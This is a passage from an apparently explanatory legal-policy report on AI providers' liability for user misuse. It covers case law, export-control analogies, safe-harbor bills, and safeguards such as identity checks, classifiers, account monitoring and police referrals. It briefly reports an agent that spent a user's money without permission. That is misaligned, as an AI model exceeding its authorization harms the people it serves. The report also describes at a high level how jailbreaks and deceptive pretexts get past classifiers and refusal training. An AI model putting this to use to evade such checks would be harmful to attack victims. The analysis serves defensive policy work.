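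| Case | What the supplier knew or allegedly knew | What it did or allegedly did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Sales (1943) | Officials had warned that lawbreaking doctors used it | Promoted and discounted huge morphine orders | Conviction upheld |
| Taamneh (2023) | ISIS was using its platform | Served ISIS like everyone else | Claim rejected |
| Smith & Wesson (2025) | Some dealers supplied traffickers | Sold through distributors on equal terms | Claim rejected |
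| Atchley (2026) | A militia controlled the customer | Paid bribes and gave free goods | Claim may proceed |
| Cox (2026) | Which connections carried piracy, but not who was responsible | Kept serving most of them | Verdict overturned |
| Cisco (2026) | China would use the system against Falun Gong | Built it for that purpose | No such claim under the statutes |

A provider that merely left the burglar's account open in May would fall between Cox and Direct Sales. It had been warned about a specific customer, but it did not offer him a discount or encourage him. The provider would describe its conduct as a failure to act, but the clinic could reply that the provider acted by running the model on its servers throughout the second burglary. The clinic's case would be much stronger if an employee had also raised the user's limits or relaxed a safeguard for him after the complaint. Trusted access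 creates a similar risk of liability, because staff choose those customers individually and give them abilities that others lack.

Jane Doe has a better case for knowledge than the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because an OpenAI employee allegedly restored her stalker's account after an automated system flagged it, and because she reported the abuse to OpenAI herself. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI banned the shooter's first account, and its decision not to call the police looks like the inaction that Taamneh protects. The advice ChatGPT allegedly gave the shooter about weapons is a better example of help, but the plaintiffs would have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew about it, or persuade a judge that the company knows whatever its model has processed.

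Judges should be wary of that second argument. A company ordinarily knows what its employees learn at work. If it also "knew" the contents of every conversation with its chatbot, the requirement of knowledge would mean very little. A fairer rule would count as knowledge the alerts that a provider's own system sends to staff for review, whether or not anyone opens them. Courts in some settings also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court applied this to a company that believed there was a high probability of wrongdoing and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A court might reach the same conclusion about a provider that turned off a detection system because it kept identifying real criminals. Never having built such a system probably would not count as knowledge, though a jury could still find the provider negligent.

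### Florida's criminal inquiry

Besides suing OpenAI, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal inquiry into the company over the Florida State shooting. Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime is guilty of the crime itself, but jurors normally have to find that the helper consciously intended the crime. A chatbot cannot stand trial, and nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the gunman to succeed. Prosecutors might find it easier to allege culpable negligence, which is extreme carelessness that can support a manslaughter charge. They would still have to rebut OpenAI's claim that it could not have known about the plan.

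Uthmeier has also proposed a state law on the part chatbots play in crimes. Legislators could avoid the problem of intent by creating a narrower offense, such as continuing to serve a user whom the company's reviewers had judged dangerous.

### How dual-use export controls work

Governments have long regulated goods that are both useful and dangerous, such as machine tools that can make car parts or missile parts. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules for such dual-use items. An exporter works through roughly these steps:

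1. It classifies the item. BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, described by their technical features. Most ordinary commercial products are not on it.
2. It checks the destination. The reason for listing the item and the country it is going to determine whether the exporter needs a license. Some exports qualify for an exception.
3. It checks the customer. BIS publishes an Entity List of organizations that need special permission to receive American items. It added NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, in 2021.
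4. It checks the use. Under "catch-all" rules, even an unlisted item needs a license if the exporter knows that it will go into, for example, a chemical weapons program.
5. It resolves any red flags before shipping. These include a buyer who will not say what the product is for, or whose business has no use for it.
6. It stops if it learns of a violation. An exporter may not go on servicing an item that it knows someone exported illegally.

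Under export controls, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS infers it when a company consciously disregards the facts or avoids learning them. BIS also tells exporters in its guidance not to "self-blind." This standard is much stricter than the one in Smith & Wesson, where the manufacturers could keep selling even though they knew some dealers were breaking the law.

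An export rule that took effect in 2022 addresses a problem especially similar to that of AI agents. It lets companies export many hacking-related tools to most countries without a license, so that defenders can share them quickly. This exception does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 adds a catch-all rule for cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed to spy covertly on people through their data. An exporter needs authorization if national authorities tell it that an unlisted item may be meant for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter finds through its own checks that the item is intended for such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a license. A general-purpose agent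 would usually fall outside this rule because it isn't specially designed for surveillance, even if a stalker uses it to spy on someone.

### An export-style system for agents

A provider could copy much of the export control system. It would test each model and list its dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks without help. Customers who wanted those abilities would have to show who they were and why they needed them. A catch-all rule would cover everything else. For example, if a customer claimed to be testing a client's network but could not show the client's permission, the agent would stop until someone resolved the question. The provider would check new accounts against those it had already banned, and it would stop serving a customer once it knew that the customer had attacked someone.

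This approach would have helped the clinic. In March, the user's claim to be a security tester would have been a red flag if he could not support it. In May, the provider would have closed his account under the last rule. Reviewers could also ask whether anything about the request remains unexplained, which is a more useful question than whether the customer intends a crime.

Screening customers works much less well on a mass market. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to attackers, and its screening system flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. The system would flag 9,000 attackers and about a million honest users, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If the provider screened only the 50,000 accounts that wanted its most powerful hacking features, and 500 of those belonged to attackers, the system would flag 450 attackers and 495 honest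 users. Staff could reasonably contact all 945. An exporter of machine tools is usually in this second position, with few enough customers to question each one.

Export rules also assume that something leaves the country. A customer of a hosted model receives text while the weights stay on the provider's servers, and BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was a service, not an export of the computer. Software that a company has published for anyone to download generally falls outside the American rules, so an open-weight model could escape them even though its provider has given up all control over who uses it. A rule issued in January 2025 would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

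The Commerce Department used export controls the following year despite the doubt about services. On June 12, 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government got a result almost at once, while the Tumbler Ridge families were still waiting in December for a ruling on whether OpenAI owed them a duty. But the order applied to whole models, so lawful customers lost access that they would have kept under a system built around known bad customers.

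### What victims of spyware have won

Export controls protect national security and foreign policy, and the penalties go to the government. The American statute gives a hacked clinic no right to sue. The clinic would also struggle to use a violation to establish negligence per se, because Congress did not write the rules to protect businesses from hackers. The European rule on surveillance does address human rights, but it also leaves enforcement to the authorities.

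People harmed by a dangerous export therefore have to sue on other grounds. The leading example is WhatsApp's case against NSO Group, which sells spyware called Pegasus to governments. In 2019, Pegasus attacks sent through WhatsApp's servers targeted about 1,400 phones, including those of journalists and human rights activists. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the federal court in Northern California held that NSO had violated federal and state hacking laws and broken its contract with WhatsApp. A jury then awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025, Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, and NSO appealed.

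WhatsApp did not need to prove aiding and abetting, because the court treated NSO itself as a hacker. NSO had argued that its government customers operated Pegasus, but WhatsApp presented evidence that they did little more than choose a phone number. A victim might argue that a user who types one sentence and leaves an agent to work overnight does similarly little. The provider would cite the Perplexity ruling and add that NSO built Pegasus to break into phones. NSO also needed export licenses from Israel's defense ministry, but these did not protect it from liability in California.

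The money was awarded to WhatsApp, not to the people whose phones NSO's customers had searched. Some other victims have sued NSO themselves. American courts dismissed a suit by the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi because they lacked jurisdiction over NSO. A court in California also dismissed a suit by journalists from El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, but an appeals court revived it in July 2025. People attacked using OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents can at least sue a company based in California. But they would have to prove far more about what the company knew, because most of its customers are not trying to break into anything.

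## Safe harbors: legal protection in exchange for precautions

A provider usually learns whether its safeguards were good enough when a jury decides, years after an attack. A safe harbor can settle much of that question earlier, because the legislature lists the precautions that earn a provider some protection from lawsuits. The provider and the public may both gain, but third-party victims lose part of their claim without their consent.

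The strongest protection is full immunity. It often takes the form of an affirmative defense, which means the company wins if it proves it took the listed precautions, even if it was careless in some other way. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is weaker because the victim can still win by proving carelessness. A cap limits how much the victim can collect. Some safe harbors block only punitive damages, which come on top of compensation. Even without a safe harbor, a jury can treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care.

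Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes another way to limit the protection, which is to make a provider immune only from claims by its own customers, who chose to use the agent and could have negotiated terms. Third-party victims would keep every claim they have now. None of the AI bills so far has taken this approach.

### Three AI bills

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the narrowest safe harbor, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. A developer would be immune from liability for errors its AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, test results and limitations, along with the standing instructions that shape its behavior. It could redact only trade secrets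 unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction. It would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure.

Senator Lummis argues in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that current law exposes developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Neither her argument nor her bill, S. 2081, applies when the user is an attacker, because an attacker is not serving a client and an agent that breaks into a clinic as instructed has not made an error. But the bill would prevent some third parties from suing developers. If an engineer relied on an AI system's faulty calculation and a footbridge collapsed, an injured pedestrian could sue the engineer but not the developer. PolicySoup's *S.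 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still shows the bill in committee.

California's SB 813 originally offered much broader protection. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defense to claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

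Trial lawyers opposed the bill because it took away legal claims, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because terms such as "heightened care" were vague. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. In April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. Later versions dropped the presumption too, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

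Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so victims in California have not lost any right to sue. No company has to hire an auditor, and the state has until January 1, 2028, to decide who qualifies as an approved auditor.

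Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from liability only for "critical harm." The bill defines this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct that involved "no meaningful human intervention" and would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would be immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on its test results.

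These terms have some strange consequences. A developer could owe damages for an attack that seriously injured 99 people but not for one that seriously injured 100. The developer's claim to immunity also grows stronger as the agent carries out more of the crime alone, because a hacker who directs every step of an attack is clearly intervening, while one who types a sentence and leaves the agent to work overnight may not be.

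The conditions are also easy to meet. The developer writes its own protocol, which must say whether outsiders assess the model but does not have to require that they do. The bill requires the developer to have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that later neglected its promised monitoring could argue that it was still immune.

OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, and reports that critics consider this bill unusually permissive. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026).

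Illinois legislators did pass another bill that spring, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Their support weakens the argument that legislators must offer companies immunity to get them to accept scrutiny.

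| | RISE Act | SB 813, first version | SB 813, as signed | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Developers of AI that professionals use | Anyone sued over a certified model or application | Nobody | Developers of the most expensive models |
| What they must do | Publish documents and keep them current | Obtain private certification | Audits are voluntary | Publish a protocol and a report |
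| Claims barred | Errors in professional work, unless reckless | Injury and property damage, unless intentional | None | Disasters, unless intentional or reckless |
| What victims of an attack keep | All claims | Claims for intentional misconduct, and those outside injury and property damage | All claims | All claims below the thresholds |
| Status | In Senate committee | Replaced in 2025 | Law since September 2026 | Back in Assignments Committee since May 2026 |

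### Whether Congress would block misuse claims

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." This protection would be simpler than a safe harbor and potentially far broader, and developers would not have to take any precautions in return. These are only recommendations, so they do not affect any pending lawsuit.

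If Congress adopted them, the effect would depend on the wording. The White House also wants states to keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against developers, and negligence law is very general. The statute could be read to block only fines and special liability rules for AI, which would let the Tumbler Ridge families continue their suits. It could also be read to treat damages for a user's crime as a penalty on the developer, in which case most of those claims would fail.

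The first reading fits the words better, because compensation is not ordinarily a penalty. But victims could not rely on that reading, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that a ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked ordinary negligence suits. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility of a shield like the one that protects gun makers. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* contrasts the proposal with Section 230. Unlike Section 230, a shield for misuse would not be limited to claims about publishing, so it could cover an agent that breaks into a network.

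Congress could avoid the ambiguity by mentioning tort law expressly. Senator Blackburn's draft bill, released the same month, would not preempt any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law," as Barnes & Thornburg quote it. It would also give victims new claims against developers, including for financial harm and psychological anguish.

### What older shields have done

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, after cities and crime victims had sued gun makers. It bars most suits against makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of their guns, and requires very little of them in return. Victims can still sue over negligent entrustment, or over a knowing violation of a law on selling or marketing guns if the violation led to the harm. Another exception covers defective guns, but if a deliberate crime caused the shooting, the act treats that crime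 as the only proximate cause.

Victims have won money through these exceptions. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury awarded nearly $6 million to two police officers in a case against a shop that sold a pistol to a man buying it for the teenager who later shot them. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School argued that Remington's marketing of the rifle used in the shooting had violated Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices. The state's Supreme Court let that claim proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers agreed to pay $73 million in 2022. The act's effect on gun makers' precautions is harder to measure, because the act ended many of the suits in which courts would have examined them.

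If a similar law covered AI, the hypothetical clinic might keep its claim over the May break-in, because the provider knew this customer was a burglar. The clinic would probably lose any negligence claim over the March break-in, even if the provider had turned off its monitoring to save money.

The same act contains a safe harbor that requires a real precaution. A handgun owner who secures the gun with a lock or in a safe is generally immune if someone takes it without permission and commits a crime with it. Unlike publishing a safety protocol, locking up a gun directly reduces the danger.

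State cybersecurity laws set stricter conditions for protection. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies an affirmative defense to tort claims over data breaches if they follow a written security program based on a recognized framework, such as NIST's. When the framework changes, they have a year to update their programs. Utah's 2021 law denies the defense to a company that knew of the threat and failed to act within a reasonable time. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects companies only from punitive damages. Courts have published few decisions applying Ohio's defense, so there is little evidence on whether it has improved security.

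The copyright safe harbor of 1998 depends on what a company does after a complaint. A website does not owe damages for infringing material that users upload if, among other conditions, it removes the material promptly after notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. It does not have to search for infringement. Copyright owners can get material removed without going to court, but the system also encourages websites to remove lawful material. A 2016 study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that nearly 30% of a large sample of automated removal requests were questionable.

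A similar rule would suit the Grok images and stalkers' accounts, where the harm continues after the victim complains. It would help a hospital less if it discovers a break-in the next morning.

Cox's experience shows that a safe harbor's incentive depends on how likely companies are to be held liable without it. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that Cox, an internet provider, had lost its copyright safe harbor because it did not seriously enforce its policy on repeat infringers. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in Cox's favor made it much harder to hold internet providers liable for their users' copyright infringement, so they now have less reason to enforce these policies. Similarly, AI providers will not do much to earn protection from victims' claims if those claims were likely to fail anyway.

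### What the public gets for the lost claims

Supporters of safe harbors argue that clear rules let companies invest without guessing what a jury will think. Disclosure can also help victims who keep their claims, because they can use a provider's published tests and instructions as evidence. A safe harbor can also reward precautions that negligence law fails to encourage.

The earlier example of 40 intrusions a year, each costing $2 million, shows how. Checking customers whose agents probed other people's networks would cost the provider $6 million and prevent ten intrusions. If the provider skipped the check, each victim could show only a one-in-four chance that it would have stopped their intrusion, so none could prove that skipping it caused their loss. Suppose victims also win $15 million a year from the provider over other failures. The check would reduce those payments by a quarter,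 or $3.75 million. That is less than the check's $6 million cost, so the provider would not run it.

If the law offered immunity to any provider that runs the check, the provider would spend $6 million on it to avoid paying $15 million. Total losses would fall from $80 million to $60 million, and uncompensated losses would fall from $65 million to $60 million. Victims as a group would be better off, but the entire benefit would go to the ten organizations that avoided an attack. The other 30 would receive no compensation, whereas without the immunity they could have expected about $11 million in total.

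A law requiring the check would do better than a safe harbor, because it would prevent the same ten intrusions without limiting the other victims' claims. Uncompensated losses would therefore fall to about $49 million. A safe harbor makes most sense when legislators cannot agree on a requirement or do not know enough to write one.

That lack of knowledge is also a reason to doubt the safe harbor. Haykel warns that new AI abilities can make a safeguard obsolete within weeks or months. He points to OpenAI's early agent Operator, which spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases. If OpenAI could misjudge its own safeguards, an outside certifier could too.

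Immunity also removes the reason to do more than the list requires. Suppose that, after qualifying, the provider finds that another precaution costing $3 million would prevent $10 million in harm. Taking that precaution would no longer reduce the damages it has to pay. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar objection to SB 813, and added that companies using a certified product would have a reason not to look for dangers, since they could lose their protection only through intentional misconduct.

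### A hospital attacked despite the protocol

Suppose a provider publishes and follows a safety protocol that covers testing before release and monitoring for weapons but does not address customers who probe other people's networks. A hacker uses the provider's agent to break into a hospital and wreck its computers, causing $8 million in losses. Suppose also that a jury would find the provider careless for not checking such customers, accept that a check would have stopped this attack, and hold the provider responsible for the full loss.

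| Protection for following the protocol | What the hospital could recover |
|---|---|
| None, or compliance is only evidence | $8 million |
| Full immunity | Nothing |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $8 million, because it can prove carelessness |
| Cap of $1 million | $1 million |
| No punitive damages | $8 million |
| Immunity to customers' claims only | $8 million, unless the hospital is also a customer and the immunity covers attacks by other users |

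The provider could argue that it did everything the public asked, and that the legislature should fix the list if it was too short. But if the provider had been careful, the hospital would have lost its negligence suit even without a safe harbor. Full immunity changes the result only when the provider complied but was still careless, or when the jury would have wrongly blamed a careful provider. The case for immunity rests on the jury's mistakes, and there is very little evidence on how common they would be in AI cases, since juries have hardly begun to hear such cases.

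SB 3444 would not affect this hospital's claim, because the damage falls far below the threshold. But if an agent did the same to many hospitals without meaningful human intervention, and 100 patients died or were seriously injured as a result, the harm would reach the threshold and the developer could be immune from all of their claims.

Two safe harbors could block claims by patients whose records the hacker stole. In Ohio, the hospital might have a defense because it followed a recognized security program. If the provider were also immune, the patients could sue only the hacker. Legislators could easily miss this if they consider each safe harbor separately.

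### Standards, auditors and compensation

Under SB 3444, the company seeking protection writes the standard. The company knows its model best, but nobody in the process represents the people an attacker might target. A public agency could require precautions against stalking and ordinary break-ins as well as disasters, but it might choose the wrong precautions. BSA, a software industry group, objected that SB 813 could favor particular testing methods before the science was ready. Ohio's one-year deadline for adopting changes seems too slow for agents, so an AI standard would need more frequent revision.

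A standard that covers only what a provider does before release would miss much of what matters to victims. Utah's rule on known threats is a better model. Under an AI version of that rule, a provider would lose its protection if it received a credible complaint about an account and failed to act in time, so Jane Doe and the clinic would keep their strongest claims.

The auditor's independence matters too. Haykel worries that private certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards to attract them. The final version of SB 813 directs the state to consider whether auditors are independent, and bars approved auditors from accepting payment that depends on the result. Auditors could still take money from the companies they assess. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have a government center license the auditors and review their findings, according to the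 California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to create a framework for private verifiers, PolicyRisk reports.

Even with a good standard and an honest auditor, immunity leaves the hospital without compensation for its computers. Haykel suggests requiring providers to join a compensation fund, as well as pass an audit, to gain immunity. In the example of the 40 intrusions, the provider would be $9 million better off after paying for the check and gaining immunity. If it had to put that money into a fund, each of the 30 remaining victims could receive $300,000. Lawsuits would have brought them $375,000 on average, or $250,000 after a lawyer took a third. The victims could therefore receive more from the fund than from lawsuits,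 provided that the fund cost little to run. The RISE Act, SB 813 and SB 3444 all omitted this requirement.

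## What these duties would require of safeguards

Legislators writing a safe harbor need a list of precautions, and a victim suing for negligence must name at least one that the provider should have taken. Providers already use several. Some apply before a customer gets an agent's most dangerous abilities, some while the agent works, and some only after the provider learns what a user is doing. Most of the published figures on how well these precautions work come from the providers themselves.

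### Checking who gets dangerous abilities

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack but added safeguards as a precaution. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one of them, a trusted access program. Ordinary customers get a model that refuses plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, while software monitors for suspicious activity. Customers who want to do high-risk security work must verify their identity, and research teams can apply by invitation for a more permissive model.

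The program later grew to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI gave them a model that refuses less often and can analyze compiled software without its source code.

Negligence law would call for identity checks where the harm they prevent outweighs their burden, and a system modeled on export controls would require them outright. But verifying a user's identity does not show that the user has the target's permission. The man who robbed the hypothetical clinic could have been a real security tester with a valid passport. To stop him, the provider would have had to ask whether the clinic had agreed to a test.

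For many networks, the provider can easily check that a tester has the owner's permission. The provider gives the tester a random code, the network's owner posts it on the organization's website, and the agent looks for it before starting. Web companies already use this method to confirm that someone controls a site. It works less well for research on widely used software, which may run on thousands of networks with different owners.

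OpenAI does not appear to have published how many attackers its checks have stopped. It admits that restrictions of this kind have caused "friction for good-faith work." Some researchers publish under pseudonyms, and identity documents are worth stealing. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos. A provider can limit these problems by asking only for what a particular ability requires. Anthropic's planned program for biologists, for example, would lift its restrictions on biology and leave those on hacking in place.

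### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they find one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A small group of security organizations can use the same underlying model without the hacking restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

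A victim claiming a design defect could point to this system as a reasonable alternative design, because it lets a company sell a general-purpose agent without offering the agent's best hacking skills to everyone. A competitor with an equally capable model would have to justify not having such a system.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks with the classifiers on, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them.

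In the hacking test, the classifiers blocked requests. In ordinary use, Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, so a victim's protection also depends on what Opus 4.8 will do. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but one of Anthropic's outside testers found Fable 5's more robust. The criminal who extorted at least 17 organizations in 2025 used a much older Claude model than either. Forcing an attacker to use the second-best model may therefore help a bank with good defenses a lot but do very little for a small clinic with an unpatched server.

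At launch, the classifiers switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts attackers and honest users together, so it isn't an error rate. It is also an average across all users, and biologists lost the better model for most of their work. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing, which suggests that most of the original ones were unnecessary. Fewer switches are an improvement only if the system still catches dangerous requests, so a provider ought to publish both the rate of unnecessary switches and the rate at which dangerous requests are caught.

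Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected them. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's limits on helping to build advanced AI. After researchers complained, it made the limits visible and began giving software developers a reason for each switch, according to Fortune (2026). Attackers can learn from a visible limit which wording failed, but honest customers can object or go elsewhere, and the provider can still investigate an account that keeps rewording a blocked request.

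### Watching the agent work

Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a convincing lie can defeat that training, as the espionage group showed when it posed as a security firm. Classifiers add a check that does not depend on the main model's judgment. In Claude Opus 5, a quick test reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model examines whatever the test flags, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The checks also cover files, search results and connected tools. This matters because an agent can pick up harmful instructions long after the user's first message.

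In January 2025, Anthropic published unusually clear error rates for an earlier classifier system. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. That system mainly targeted weapons such as nerve agents. Hacking is harder to distinguish from lawful work, so a provider could not assume that its hacking classifier performed as well.

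A low failure rate also protects less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. But those attempts will include dozens of failures that the provider can see. A provider that blocks each bad request without counting them loses its best evidence of an attack.

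Monitoring whole accounts catches attacks whose individual requests look harmless. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. The campaign against online shops would have stood out in such records, because one operator was probing hundreds of unrelated companies. A provider could also limit how many outside networks an unverified account may probe in a week, which few honest customers would notice.

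Under negligence law, the case for account monitoring is strongest for hosted agents that can attack networks. Business customers bear part of the burden of monitoring, since Anthropic's rule applies to them too. Anthropic promises not to train models on the stored data and to log all employee access to it.

### One billion users and a thousand planned attacks

Classifiers for hacking look for an act in progress. Predicting violence is much harder, because the provider has to guess from a conversation what somebody will do elsewhere.

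Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 planners and 999,999 other people, so the chance that a flagged user is planning violence is

990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%

People planning attacks are about a thousand times as common among flagged users as among users in general, but roughly 999 of every 1,000 flags are still false alarms. Nearly all flags are also false alarms when a mass market is screened for hackers.

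People have to review the flags. Suppose trained reviewers refer 90% of the planners they see, and 1% of the others, to specialists who investigate those cases with the same error rates.

| After review by | Planners still flagged | Other people still flagged | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| Trained reviewers | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Specialists | 802 | 100 | 89% |

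At ten minutes each, the first human review would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for around 100 people. A company with a billion users can afford that. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem, because strangers would read the conversations of a million people who were not planning an attack. Many of these people would be writing fiction or describing thoughts that frightened them.

The specialists' result is also optimistic because it assumes they make different mistakes from the reviewers. A novelist's realistic first-person murder plot, for example, may mislead both. If specialists failed to clear 20% of the innocent people who reached them, they would report 2,000 innocent people along with the 802 planners.

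The provider could wrongly flag fewer innocent people by making the detector less sensitive. If it then caught 80% of the planners and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else, strangers would read about 100,000 innocent users' conversations instead of a million. But the detector would miss 200 planners, up from ten.

A legal duty to warn therefore has to specify what triggers it. If an automated flag were enough, the police would receive about a million reports, nearly all of them useless. Even if the trigger were a reviewer's first impression, more than nine in ten reports would be false. It makes more sense to require a report when a competent investigation finds a serious threat, or would have found one.

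### Bans that survive a new account

A ban does little to protect third parties if the user can quickly open another account. To prevent this, a provider can check new accounts against banned ones for matching details, such as phone numbers, payment cards and devices. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a ban that may extend to the user's other accounts and include steps to stop the user from opening new ones.

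When the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account, OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed the account. In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, an OpenAI vice president wrote that the company discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI promised to improve its detection and focus on the most dangerous offenders. It has not given a figure for how often banned users return.

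Negligent entrustment would most directly require providers to keep banned users from opening new accounts, since it forbids supplying someone whom the provider has reason to think dangerous. Checking every new customer's identity would work best but would end anonymous use. A provider could instead check identity only when a new account resembles a banned one. Relatives who share a computer with a banned user would sometimes have to prove who they are, which is a minor burden if the ban was for planning a shooting.

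Providers also need to take care when lifting bans. OpenAI rightly reviews appeals, because some bans are mistakes. But requiring a second reviewer before restoring an account banned for threats or weapons would cost very little. If Jane Doe's allegations are true, it might have kept her stalker's account closed.

A banned user can also move to a competitor, as OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge shooter talked of doing. Companies warn each other about child abusers through Lantern, a program for sharing clues such as usernames and email addresses. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* calls for many organizations to coordinate in that field. Sharing names of people suspected of planning violence would be riskier, because one company's mistake could lock someone out of every major AI service. Companies should share only bans that a human has reviewed, and users should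 be able to see and dispute their records, as Americans can with their credit reports.

### Telling the police

According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's posts in June 2025. The company decided not to call the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning." O'Leary's letter describes a looser reporting rule, under which a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioral experts help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rule. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

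According to the letter, OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months" earlier, so at least some of the change came before the shooting. If the looser rule was already in force by February 10, reviewing recent bans under it might have led OpenAI to report this one in time. A provider that changes its criteria should routinely review recent bans, because the accounts are few and staff have already read them. The dates may also matter in court, because the federal rule that keeps later improvements out of evidence covers only changes made after the injury.

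OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says the reports are disrupting violent plots. But it did not give the number of arrests, the countries involved or the number of conversations it had screened (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the reports were justified.

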